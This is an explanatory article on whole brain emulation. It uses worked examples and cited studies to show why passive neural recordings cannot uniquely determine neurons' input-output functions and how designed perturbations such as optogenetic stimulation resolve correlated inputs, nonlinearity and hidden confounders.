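# Why passive recordings cannot uniquely identify neuron input-output functions, and why brain emulation needs perturbations

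## What a neuron's input-output function is and why an emulation needs it

Whole brain emulation aims to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. The model needs a map of the connections between neurons and, for each neuron, an input-output function, which is the rule that gives the neuron's output from its inputs. Recordings of an undisturbed brain usually fit many different sets of these functions about equally well, but the sets predict different results if a neuron is switched off or the animal encounters something new. A number of neuroscientists therefore argue that passive recordings are not enough to build an emulation, and that experimenters must also perturb neurons and measure what changes.

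### Neurons, and the tools for recording and driving them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Most of these signals cross synapses, contact points where the sending cell releases a chemical into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide, raising or lowering the receiving cell's voltage. Some pairs of neurons also share gap junctions, channels that pass current directly between them. Neuromodulators and neuropeptides are chemicals that act more slowly, spread more widely, and change how cells respond to other signals.

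When a mammalian neuron's voltage rises far enough, the neuron usually fires a spike, a voltage pulse lasting about a millisecond. Much of the information it sends is in how often and when it spikes. Most neurons of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, do not fire millisecond spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, which neuroscientists call graded signalling.

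Electrical recording measures these voltages with electrodes. In the patch-clamp method, an experimenter seals a glass pipette onto one cell's membrane and samples its electrical activity more than 10,000 times a second, usually for minutes or hours. The same pipette can also inject current. Electrode arrays record spikes from hundreds to a few thousand cells at once, but only from cells close to the electrodes.

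Calcium imaging records far more cells, but with less precise timing. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. They can follow about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, at a few frames per second or fewer. The glow also outlasts the spike. With jGCaMP8f, one of the fastest of these proteins, it takes around 40 milliseconds to fade by half.

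In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel or pump, then use light to switch those neurons on or off. A refinement called two-photon holography shapes laser light to target individual cells. Experimenters can use it to drive neurons they choose while recording a large population, according to *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026).

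These tools allow two kinds of experiment. Passive recording means measuring neural activity without directly changing any neuron. The animal may still see pictures or smell odours, because these stimuli affect neurons only through the senses and the brain's existing pathways. A perturbation is a controlled change to chosen neurons, such as activating or silencing them, while others are recorded. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, focuses on optogenetics and patch clamp for perturbations, because drugs that act on engineered receptors work over hours to days and destroying cells is usually irreversible.

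*Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) describes a trade-off in perturbing a circuit. Random stimulation makes connections easier to estimate but disrupts the natural activity that made the circuit interesting.

### The function itself

*The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compares simulating a nervous system to simulating a computer chip. Engineers need two things to simulate a chip in software: a list of its components and their connections, and the input-output behaviour of each transistor. In a nervous system, the connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which) corresponds to the list, and the neurons' input-output functions correspond to the transistors' behaviour.

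Their definition treats each neuron or muscle cell as "a spatiotemporal function mapping input traces into an output trace". A trace is one cell's activity over time, so the function may depend on past as well as current inputs. It also covers non-synaptic influences, such as neuropeptides and the cell's own spontaneous activity. The function depends on internal state, so the same inputs can produce different outputs in a roaming worm and a resting one. The definition leaves out the cell's internal mechanisms, so two neurons with different mixtures of ion channels have the same input-output function if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

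A simple version looks like this:

$$x_i(t+1) = f\Big(g_i\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t) - \theta_i\Big)\Big) + \varepsilon_i(t)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is the activity of neuron $j$ at time $t$. The model multiplies each input by a weight $W_{ij}$, the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, which is negative if $j$ inhibits $i$. It then sums the weighted inputs, subtracts the threshold $\theta_i$, and multiplies by the gain $g_i$, which sets how steeply the neuron responds. The curve $f$ turns the result into an output, and $\varepsilon_i(t)$ is noise. $f$ is often the logistic curve, $f(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. The weights, gain and threshold are the parameters an experiment has to find.

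Haspel and colleagues use nearly this form for a test network, with a logistic curve, a threshold of 0.5 and noise added before the curve is applied. Because inputs to real neurons can interact, with one synapse mattering only when another is active, they also write the function as a weighted sum of $K$ building blocks, such as the activity of one synapse or the joint activity of two. If a worm neuron only added up its inputs, $K$ would be about 30. Allowing any two synapses to interact raises $K$ to roughly 1,000, and including many three-way interactions raises it to 100,000. They use 10,000 as a working estimate but concede that nobody knows the real figure. Even the weighted sum may be too simple, since some worm neurons process separate signals in separate compartments, and a single output trace per cell would then miss part of what the cell does.

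An emulation applies each neuron's function to the current activity to compute the activity one step later, then repeats the process with the result. Each model neuron's inputs are mostly the outputs of other model neurons. A function that matches all the recordings but is wrong elsewhere can therefore push the network into a state the recordings never covered, where the errors compound.

### Simulation and emulation

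Whether it is enough for a model to behave correctly depends on what the model is for. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An *emulation* matches them by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

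Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, and it would count as a simulation. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so a vast number of different brains could have produced the same text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from whatever physical trace it left, or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the survey, made a similar point about language models in general in a May 2026 Allen Institute news article, *how far are we from a human brain simulation*. He said they are brain simulators in a sense, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

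Models built from real neural data can also reproduce a behaviour without reproducing its cause. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connects the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* to a simulated fruit fly body. The worm network receives sensory signals from the fly's body, and the team used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor-neuron activity into leg movements. The resulting model walks very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking cannot be evidence that the worm half of the model is right, and the team calls the model "biologically meaningless". They built it to warn that when a flexible enough translator connects a model brain to a body, realistic behaviour is almost no evidence that the model brain is right.

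*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a similar case. After the release of a wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber acknowledged that it was overtrained on one music track, failed on others, and made little use of its visual input.

So an emulation has to reproduce the brain's behaviour and also respond correctly when someone changes its internal parts, because two models that produce the same behaviour through different causes will respond differently to such changes.

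### The claim that recordings are not enough

Consider a neuron with two inputs, A and B, a logistic curve, a gain of 1, a threshold of 1 and no noise. In one version A has weight 2 and B has weight −1, so A drives the neuron and B restrains it. In another version both have weight 0.5. The equation gives these outputs:

| Active inputs | Weights 2 and −1 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.27 | 0.27 |
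| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| B only | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Suppose A and B always switch on and off together in the living animal, perhaps because a single cell drives both. A passive recording then contains only the top two rows, where the two versions agree exactly, and a longer recording only repeats those rows. One perturbation is enough to distinguish the versions. If an experimenter silences A with light while B is active, the output is 0.12 under one version and 0.38 under the other.

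Real circuits are messier, but people who want to build emulations worry about this kind of failure. Neuroscientists and statisticians discuss it as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data could single out one set of parameters. A system is degenerate when several sets of parameters produce the same activity.

Haspel and colleagues make the strongest claim, that establishing one neuron's influence on another will generally require stimulating the first and recording the second. They call it "essentially impossible" to estimate neuronal interactions from behaviour or even from ongoing neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues argue more cautiously that passive recordings constrain the possible functions but are often insufficient to specify the parameters uniquely, even when the connectome is known. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov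 and colleagues (2026) describe much of neuroscience as an underdetermined inverse problem, in which researchers infer hidden parameters from activity, and add that more data alone does not remove the ambiguity.

These works share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent works would be. Konrad Kording, Gal Haspel and Edward Boyden co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2026 paper, Anton Arkhipov and Philip Shiu co-wrote both the 2025 survey and the 2026 paper, and the survey cites Haspel and colleagues for the claim. The works are better treated as one position supported by one set of arguments. One argument, from the theory of causal inference, is that establishing a cause generally takes an intervention. The other is that modellers have found circuits with quite different parameters that produce nearly the same activity.

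Both arguments allow exceptions. "Generally" is weaker than "always", and it may be possible to infer a neuron's weights from passive recordings alone if its inputs vary independently of one another. "Often insufficient" is also a much weaker claim than "essentially impossible", and which is right probably depends on the circuit, the recording and what one already knows about the wiring.

### Three questions inside the claim

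Whether unlimited passive data could determine the parameters is a question of structural identifiability, which can be answered mathematically for a given model. In the example above, the data could not determine them, because A and B are always active or silent together. If each were sometimes active without the other, even once in a thousand moments, an endless noiseless recording would contain all four rows of the table and would determine the parameters. The answer also depends on whether the recording includes every neuron that matters. A hidden cell that drives both A and the neuron under study can make A appear to influence that neuron when it does not.

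A parameter is practically identifiable only if the data that anyone can actually collect are enough to estimate it, which is a much stricter standard. If A and B differ once in a thousand moments, a short, noisy recording will give a good estimate of their combined effect and a terrible estimate of the difference between them. Real recordings are short, noisy and incomplete. On the survey's website, Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it covers at least 95% of the neurons and of the brain's volume, and no one has achieved that at single-neuron resolution in any animal. The closest cases are larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain, and *C. elegans*, at about half of the neurons. Typical sessions last minutes to hours, and calcium imaging often takes between 1 and 30 frames a second. So a parameter that is identifiable in theory may be impractical to estimate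 in the laboratory, and a perturbation can be worth doing just because it gives the answer sooner.

Advocates of perturbation do not generally insist that an emulation have the exact parameters. Wiring differs from worm to worm, so Haspel and colleagues would measure how the functions vary across many animals and draw each simulated worm's parameters from that distribution. The aim is for a group of, say, a thousand simulated worms to react to any stimulation as a group of real worms does. Kording and colleagues describe their inferred parameters as an "equivalence class" that summarises the net effect of unresolved details. They judge these parameters by how well they predict, especially under perturbations not used to fit them.

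On this view, two parameter sets that give identical responses to every input and every intervention are equally good, so there is no need to choose between them. The two neurons in the table are not equivalent in this sense, because they respond differently when A fires without B. In an animal whose A and B always fire together, either version would work until an injury, a drug or new learning made A and B fire separately. Someone modeling a healthy worm crawling about might accept that risk, but someone who wants to test drugs on the model could not.

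It is also unsettled how much detail an emulation must get right. Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal emulation to include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types, at least point neurons (model cells without spatial extent) and dynamics at the speed of spiking. These criteria specify the kind of model but not how accurate its parameters must be, and the survey treats faithfulness as a separate quantity to be measured afterwards. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) think it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical. If they are right, nobody can yet say which errors in a neuron's input-output function an emulation could safely contain.

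## The mathematics when every input is recorded: correlated activity and interchangeable parameters

Recording a neuron and every cell that sends it input prevents hidden causes from misleading the analysis. Fitting the neuron's input-output function can still fail, however long the recording is, for three reasons. For some parameters, a change in one can exactly cancel the effect of a change in another. Inputs can rise and fall together so closely that the recording holds little information about their separate effects. And undisturbed activity may never drive the neuron through the part of its range where its response is nonlinear.

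### Structural and practical identifiability

Even for simple systems, it can be hard to establish whether a model is structurally identifiable, meaning that perfect and unlimited data would single out one set of parameters. *Structural Identifiability of Compartmental Models* (Meshkat and Shiu, 2025) surveys models of how a substance, such as a drug, moves between connected pools, such as blood and tissue. It reports that mathematicians have not fully determined which of these models are identifiable, even when all the equations are linear.

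Identifiability also depends on what the experimenter measures. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists two common mistakes: copying a conclusion from a textbook example with a different measurement scheme, and not redoing the analysis after changing the equations. So nobody can say whether a neuron's parameters are identifiable from passive recordings without an equation for the neuron and a list of the recorded variables.

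Practical identifiability is the stricter standard, but it has no universally accepted mathematical definition, according to *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025). Researchers usually test it in one of two ways. They can compute a profile likelihood by holding one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and measuring how much the fit worsens. If it barely worsens, the data hardly constrain that parameter. Or they can compute the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move in each direction. If the matrix is singular, the parameters can move slightly in at least one direction without worsening the fit. For the simple neurons below, the standard error of each estimate (its typical distance from the true value) is a sufficient measure.

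### Parameters that trade off exactly

The model neuron from the previous section computes $f\big(g(\sum_j W_j x_j - \theta)\big)$, with gain $g$, weights $W_j$ and threshold $\theta$. Doubling the gain while halving the weights and threshold leaves the quantity inside $f$ unchanged for every input. A neuron with gain 1, weights 2 and −1, and threshold 1 therefore behaves the same as one with gain 2, weights 1 and −0.5, and threshold 0.5. Silencing or activating the input cells cannot distinguish them either.

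Modellers conventionally deal with this by setting the gain to 1 and fitting the other parameters, which amounts to estimating the products $gW_j$ and $g\theta$. Meshkat and Shiu review general methods for rewriting an unidentifiable model in terms of parameter combinations that the data determine.

The choice of gain doesn't matter if an emulation only has to reproduce unperturbed activity. It matters when something acts between the weights and the gain. Suppose an experimenter injects a current worth 0.5 units of input into the neuron through a pipette while both input cells are silent. With gain 1 the output is $f(0.5-1)=0.38$, and with gain 2 it is $f(2(0.5-0.5))=0.50$. A learning rule that adds a fixed amount to a synapse would also distinguish the two settings, as would comparing the fitted weights with synapse sizes measured under a microscope. Parameter settings are interchangeable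 only if they give the same predictions for every intervention the emulation has to cover.

Some parameters remain interchangeable even when cells are stimulated one at a time. One neuron often contacts another at several synapses, and if the receiving neuron simply adds up its inputs, only the synapses' combined weight affects its output. Stimulating the sending cell activates all of these synapses together, so it can't reveal their individual weights. This ambiguity doesn't matter until a drug blocks one kind of receptor or one of the synapses grows.

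Gain and weight are also hard to separate in whole networks. Shen and Hu (2025), in *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed networks of randomly connected neurons whose responses flatten out at high and low input. The neurons' covariance depends on connection strength multiplied by the average slope of their response curves. Stronger connections push activity into the flat parts of the curves, which lowers the average slope, and the product stays close to 1 throughout the networks' chaotic regime. Two networks with quite different synaptic strengths can therefore have covariance patterns of almost the same shape. The ambiguity is not total, because Shen and Hu also offer a way to infer the network's parameters from recordings.

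Models with hidden variables have even more freedom. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and Nejatbakhsh, 2026) studies models in which a few hidden variables evolve over time and generate the recorded activity. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the data determine the hidden variables only up to an affine transformation, so any reversible linear mixture of them, plus a constant, fits equally well. With interventions, only the variables' order, units and zero points remain undetermined (permutation, scaling and shift). These are conventions, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The mixture matters because it changes which variable drives which, so an emulation with the wrong mixture would give wrong predictions when someone perturbed a single variable.

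### Correlated inputs

The previous section's example had two inputs that always fired together. Real inputs are rarely that extreme, so the useful question is how much a given amount of correlation costs. The answer is easiest to derive for a neuron that just adds up its inputs:

$$y = \sum_j w_j x_j + \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, independent from sample to sample, and the inputs have mean zero. Put $N$ samples of the inputs in a table $X$, with one row per sample and one column per input. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the weights that minimise the summed squared gap between the predicted and recorded outputs:

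$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Substituting $y = Xw + \eta$ shows that the estimate equals the true weights plus an error, $\hat w - w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \eta$. The covariance of that error is

$$\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs along which the activity varies without correlation, and each eigenvalue $\mu_k$ is the variance along one of them. Inverting the matrix keeps the directions and replaces each $\mu_k$ by $1/\mu_k$, so

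$$\text{error variance along direction } k = \frac{\sigma^2}{N\mu_k}, \qquad \text{total squared error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_k \frac{1}{\mu_k}$$

Because the total is a sum of reciprocals, one direction with very little variance can outweigh all the others.

Take two inputs, A and B, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.99. The two directions are "A and B up together", with variance 1.99, and "A up while B is down", with variance 0.01. Let the noise variance be 1 and the recording 1,000 samples long. Then suppose an experimenter stimulates each input independently, adding variance 1 to each:

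| Direction | Passive variance | Standard error | Variance with stimulation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 1.99 | 0.02 | 2.99 | 0.02 |
| A against B | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.03 |

The passive recording estimates the combined effect of A and B almost as well as the stimulated one does, but its error on the difference between their effects (measured along a direction of unit length) is ten times as large. Because error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, the passive recording would need about 100 times as much data to match the stimulated one. If the correlation were exactly 1, the smaller variance would be zero and no amount of data would help, so the failure would be structural rather than practical.

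Even when two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, passive recordings can distinguish some sets of weights. In the previous section's table, one neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and the other has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. These lie 2.1 units apart along the "A against B" direction, or nearly seven standard errors, so 1,000 passive samples would easily separate the neurons if they added up their inputs linearly. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 lie only 0.28 from the equal pair, which is less than one standard error.

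Modellers often check a fit by predicting a stretch of recording they held back. For passive data this check has a blind spot. The average squared prediction error on new passive data is each direction's error variance multiplied by that direction's variance, summed over all $K$ inputs:

$$\sum_k \mu_k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N\mu_k} = \frac{K\sigma^2}{N}$$

The eigenvalues cancel, so a poorly estimated direction does not lower the score. In the example, the typical error is 0.045, compared with noise of size 1, so the model looks excellent. But if the experimenter raises A by one unit and lowers B by one, the standard error of the prediction is 0.45.

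Stimulation has to be independent across inputs to fix this. Haspel and colleagues describe random stimulation as adding the identity matrix to the covariance matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. A flash of light that drives A and B equally adds variance only to their shared activity, which already varied a lot, and leaves the difference between their weights as uncertain as before. A sound or picture that excited A without B would help as much as a laser, but an experimenter can rarely find a stimulus that separates two chosen cells deep in a brain.

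The same algebra applies when geneticists try to work out which genes regulate which. *Decoding gene regulatory networks from single-cell RNA velocity* (2026) contains a theorem about a target gene controlled by $K$ regulators plus a constant baseline rate. If the regulators' activity over time, together with the constant, does not span all $K+1$ dimensions, some nonzero change to the parameters leaves the output exactly the same. Perturbations restore identifiability exactly when the combined data span all $K+1$ dimensions. In a neuron, the constant corresponds to the threshold, so the effect of an input cell that fires at a perfectly steady rate throughout the recording cannot be distinguished from a slight change in threshold, even if the cell is not correlated with any other input.

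### How much of the space natural activity fills

Strong correlations are common in neural recordings. Haspel and colleagues report that, in recordings of even a few hundred neurons, the smallest components of the activity are generally thousands of times smaller than the largest. They expect random stimulation to bring the components within a factor of about three of each other in size.

According to *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026), neural activity is low-dimensional partly because of strong recurrent connections, which feed a population's output back into it. Stronger recurrence lets longer chains of synapses contribute to the covariation between two neurons. These chains differ a lot from pair to pair, so some pairs are far more correlated than others, and the activity is concentrated in relatively few directions.

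In the random networks that Shen and Hu analysed, the dimension of the activity falls steeply as recurrence gets stronger. They measure dimension as a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the activity varies equally in every direction. For slow fluctuations it is $(1-g_\text{eff}^2)^2$, where $g_\text{eff}$ is the product of connection strength and average slope. The dimension drops from 0.56 at $g_\text{eff}=0.5$ to 0.04 at $g_\text{eff}=0.9$, where a network of 1,000 neurons fluctuates as if it had about 40 independent directions. Strong recurrence therefore makes a brain's wiring harder to infer from its activity.

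Control engineers have a name for activity that avoids the problem. A signal $x$ is persistently exciting if there is some window length $L$ and some constant $\alpha > 0$ such that, wherever the window starts,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{s=t}^{t+L-1} x(s)\,x(s)^\top \succeq \alpha I$$

This condition means that within every window, the activity varies by at least $\alpha$ in every direction. $\alpha$ then sets a lower bound on the eigenvalues and an upper bound on the error. Engineers who want to identify a machine usually choose its inputs to satisfy a condition like this. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a review of such methods, describes the ideal input as one that excites all of a system's modes, balanced against the cost of collecting data. A neuroscientist making a passive recording does not choose the inputs.

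Haspel and colleagues simulated about 1,000 random networks of 100 neurons, varying the noise, the density of connections and the share of neurons perturbed, and fitted a model to each. Longer recordings improved the models' predictions somewhat, artificial perturbations improved them much more, and combining the two worked best. Every neuron was visible, so hidden cells cannot explain the difference.

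### Designing the perturbation

If the error depends on the sum of reciprocal eigenvalues, an experimenter can choose stimulation to make that sum small. Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, a study in the journal *eLife*, worked out how. Their model is linear:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + \xi(t)$$

$x(t)$ is the activity of all the nodes, which can be neurons or brain regions. $A$ holds the connections between them, $u(t)$ is the experimenter's input, $B$ specifies which nodes that input reaches, and $\xi(t)$ is noise. The team assumed that $B$ is known and estimated $A$ by least squares. For a long recording of $T$ steps, the total squared error is approximately

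$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\xi)\sum_i \frac{1}{\mu_i}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\xi)$ is the noise variance added up over all the nodes. This is the result for a single neuron, applied to every neuron in the network at once.

Their opening example is a small simulated network with two modes, patterns of activity that each have their own frequency and rate of decay. One mode oscillates at 10 Hz and persists, while the other oscillates at 40 Hz and dies away. In the passive recording, the 40 Hz mode soon vanished, so nearly all the variance belonged to the 10 Hz mode, and the estimated connections among the nodes that carried the 40 Hz mode were badly wrong. They then simulated the network again with a single sharp impulse, which mainly affected those nodes. The 40 Hz mode regained variance, and the estimate improved substantially. A sinusoidal input also improved the estimate.

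The input should therefore raise all the eigenvalues as evenly as possible, rather than amplify whatever is already large. For a rhythmic input, this means matching the network's own frequencies. In a network with modes at 10 and 20 Hz, an input containing both frequencies gave a smaller error than either frequency alone. The error was also smaller than with an input that spread the same total energy evenly over all frequencies, which is a standard choice in engineering.

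The location of the stimulation also matters. In a seven-node network, the best single place for an impulse was a hub node that sends connections to the others and receives none, because the impulse spread from there into every mode. When the score left out the hub's own connections, stimulating either node of the most heavily damped pair worked about as well as stimulating the hub. An experimenter doesn't know the modes in advance, so Ogino and colleagues propose starting from a rough estimate and refining the stimulation in rounds.

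They also measured how much stimulation shortens the recording needed. They simulated five networks with different wiring, estimated each one's connections from short recordings, and used a classifier to identify the network from the estimates. With 20 time steps of passive data, the classifier was right 24.2% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. With a well-placed impulse, it was right 78.2% of the time. Passive data needed about 200 steps to reach a comparable accuracy. This tenfold difference is much smaller than the factor of 100 in the two-input example. The ratio should vary between networks because it depends on how weak the weakest directions are before stimulation.

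The reviewers of *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, identified several limits on these results. The first version did not test what happens when the model is wrong, although real neural dynamics are unlikely to be linear and researchers are unlikely to know $B$ perfectly. The team added simulations in which the error grew with the strength of the nonlinearity, but perturbation still helped to recover the hidden mode. The reviewers also asked for a comparison with stimulation at random places, and in the revised version the designed stimulation worked better. They pointed out that the vertical axis on one plot of the iterative procedure did not start at zero, and that the error actually fell by about 33%. The team kept the axis and added a warning that the size of the improvement is specific to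 that case.

The reviewers listed no remaining weaknesses in their final assessment and called the basic point about passive data a "wakeup call" to people who estimate connectivity from such data. However, all of the evidence comes from simulations in arbitrary units, with every node observed. The underlying formula is standard statistics, so animal experiments need to test whether real circuits are close enough to linear, and real stimulation precise enough, for the designs to work.

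### Response curves that activity never explores

Neurons are nonlinear, and a recording may cover only part of a neuron's input-output function. The model neuron's logistic curve, for example, is almost straight near its midpoint. When the total drive $u$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the curve stays within 0.003 of the line $0.5 + 0.25u$. A modeller who recorded only in this range could fit either function, but the two give very different predictions for a strong stimulus. At $u=4$, the logistic curve gives 0.98 and the line gives 1.5.

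How serious this problem is depends on what the modeller already assumes. If the neuron is known to follow a logistic curve exactly, any stretch of the curve determines the rest, so its parameters are structurally identifiable even from calm activity, though in practice noise would hide the slight bend in that stretch. If the modeller uses a flexible function, such as a deep network, even perfect data from the calm stretch don't constrain the curve outside it, and the fitting method determines how the fitted function behaves there. The problem is worse for a silent neuron whose inputs never lift it over its threshold, because the recording gives little more than an upper bound on how strongly those inputs can drive it.

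Recordings can also leave a parameter undetermined when two inputs interact but never fire together. Suppose B's synapse amplifies A's, so that the output includes a term $w_{AB}\,x_A x_B$. If A and B are never active at the same time, this term is always zero, and $w_{AB}$ could take any value without changing the output. Stimulating one cell at a time doesn't reveal $w_{AB}$ either, unless the other cell is also active. Haspel and colleagues therefore argue that experimenters need to perturb combinations of inputs as well as single ones. A neuron with 30 inputs has 435 pairs.

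In a nonlinear neuron, stronger stimulation is not always better. In the linear theory of Ogino and colleagues the extra variance grows with the square of the stimulus strength, and safety is the main reason to hold back. For a curve $f$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the Fisher information about the weights is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t f'(u_t)^2\,x(t)\,x(t)^\top$$

which is the covariance calculation again, except that the squared slope of the curve now weights each sample. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at its midpoint and 0.0025 at $u=6$. An experimenter who drives the neuron that hard gets about a ten-thousandth of the information per sample about how the weights differ, because the output is pinned near its ceiling whatever the weights are. Strong pushes do show where the ceiling is. Estimating the weights takes pushes that keep the neuron on the steep part of its curve,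 and those are hard to choose without already knowing roughly what the curve looks like.

### When passive recording is enough

Passive recording still works well in an idealised case, and the formula used by Ogino and colleagues shows why.

Suppose a stable linear network has $n$ neurons, all recorded without measurement error, and each neuron receives independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The noise makes the activity vary by at least $\sigma^2$ in every direction, so no eigenvalue of the activity's covariance matrix is smaller than $\sigma^2$. The sum of the eigenvalues' reciprocals is then at most $n/\sigma^2$. The summed noise variance is $n\sigma^2$, so the total squared error in the estimated weights is at most about $n^2/T$. Averaged over the $n^2$ weights, the squared error is at most about $1/T$ per weight.

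The noise level cancels out because the noise that obscures each neuron's response also supplies the variation needed to measure its effect on others. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is at most 0.01, whatever the wiring. Recording that many samples at ten frames a second takes about 17 minutes.

The two-input example came out so much worse because A and B shared nearly all of their variation. Each had only 0.01 of its own, against noise of 1 in the neuron they drove. The difficulty therefore depends on how much private variation each input has compared with the noise in its target. It also depends on the size of the network. In random networks like the ones Shen and Hu studied, the typical weight shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a network of 10,000 neurons the weights would be around 0.01, so an error of 0.01 would be as large as a typical weight. The estimates would still converge, so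 this would be a practical failure that more recording might fix.

Even a small violation of the assumptions can break the guarantee. Suppose A and B again have true weights of 2 and −1, but the recording adds measurement noise with variance 0.1 to each input. As the data become unlimited, least squares converges to the wrong weights, because the noise multiplies the weights' component along each direction by $\mu_k/(\mu_k+0.1)$. This factor is 0.95 for the shared direction and 0.09 for the difference. The fitted weights are 0.61 and 0.34, so B appears excitatory although it inhibits the neuron. A longer recording makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct them. With the independent stimulation from the earlier table, the fitted weights are 1.85 and −0.88, which are still biased but have the right signs and roughly the right sizes.

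Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, found errors of this kind in a common type of model, which explains a neuron's activity by its coupling to other neurons and its tuning to outside stimuli. In their simulations, the model's estimates were systematically wrong rather than scattered around the true values. In recordings from visual cortex, auditory cortex and hippocampus, standard methods typically overestimated the coupling between neurons and underestimated the effect of stimuli, partly because of shared input from unrecorded cells. The errors shrank when the team first worked out which parameters were zero and then estimated only the rest. This helps if connections really are sparse and the selection step finds the right ones, so assumptions supply some of the information missing from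 the data.

*Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) challenges the idealised case most directly. Das and Fiete gave a range of inference methods unlimited data from every cell in a simulated circuit, so hidden neurons and short recordings could not have caused the errors. According to a Medical Xpress news report, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they kept the wiring pattern the same and strengthened all the recurrent connections, moving the circuit from weak recurrence, as in sensory processing, to strong recurrence, as in memory. In the strongly recurrent circuits, even sophisticated methods inferred connections between cells that were highly correlated but not connected. The errors came from a mismatch between the circuit's true dynamics and the model that each method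 assumed, and Das and Fiete consider some mismatch inevitable with real brains.

As a remedy, they suggest a fairly crude perturbation: a simple suppressive drive that doesn't have to target individual neurons. This would push the circuit far from its usual equilibrium, where its own favoured patterns would dominate the recorded activity less. They think that with enough data of this kind, even a simple analysis of correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to the undisturbed circuit.

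## Unrecorded neurons: when two different circuits give identical recordings

The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that the recording includes every cell that drives the neuron under study. Real recordings miss many of those cells. A hidden cell that drives two recorded neurons, called a confounder, can make one appear to influence the other, and recording for longer does not fix this.

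### Two circuits with the same statistics

Suppose a laboratory records two neurons, A and B, and finds that B tends to be active one time step after A. In one possible explanation, the shared-input circuit, a hidden neuron H drives A and then, one step later, drives B. A has no effect on B:

$$A(t) = H(t) + a(t), \qquad B(t+1) = H(t) + b(t+1)$$

H and the private noises $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1, and they vary independently of one another and from step to step. In the other explanation, the direct circuit, there is no hidden neuron and A drives B with weight 0.5:

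$$A(t) = a'(t), \qquad B(t+1) = 0.5\,A(t) + b'(t+1)$$

Here $a'$ has variance 2 and $b'$ has variance 1.5. The two circuits give the same numbers:

| Quantity | Shared-input circuit | Direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Variance of B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2 |
| Covariance of A with B one step later | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

Every other covariance, such as that between A now and A later, is zero in both circuits. If H and the noises follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the covariances determine the joint distribution of the activity, so recordings of A and B from the two circuits are statistically identical at any length. In both, the best prediction of B is half of A's last value, with a leftover variance of 1.5, so testing the prediction on held-back data can't distinguish the circuits either.

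Stimulation can distinguish the two circuits, because adding one unit of activity to A raises B by 0.5 in the direct circuit but does not change B in the shared-input circuit.

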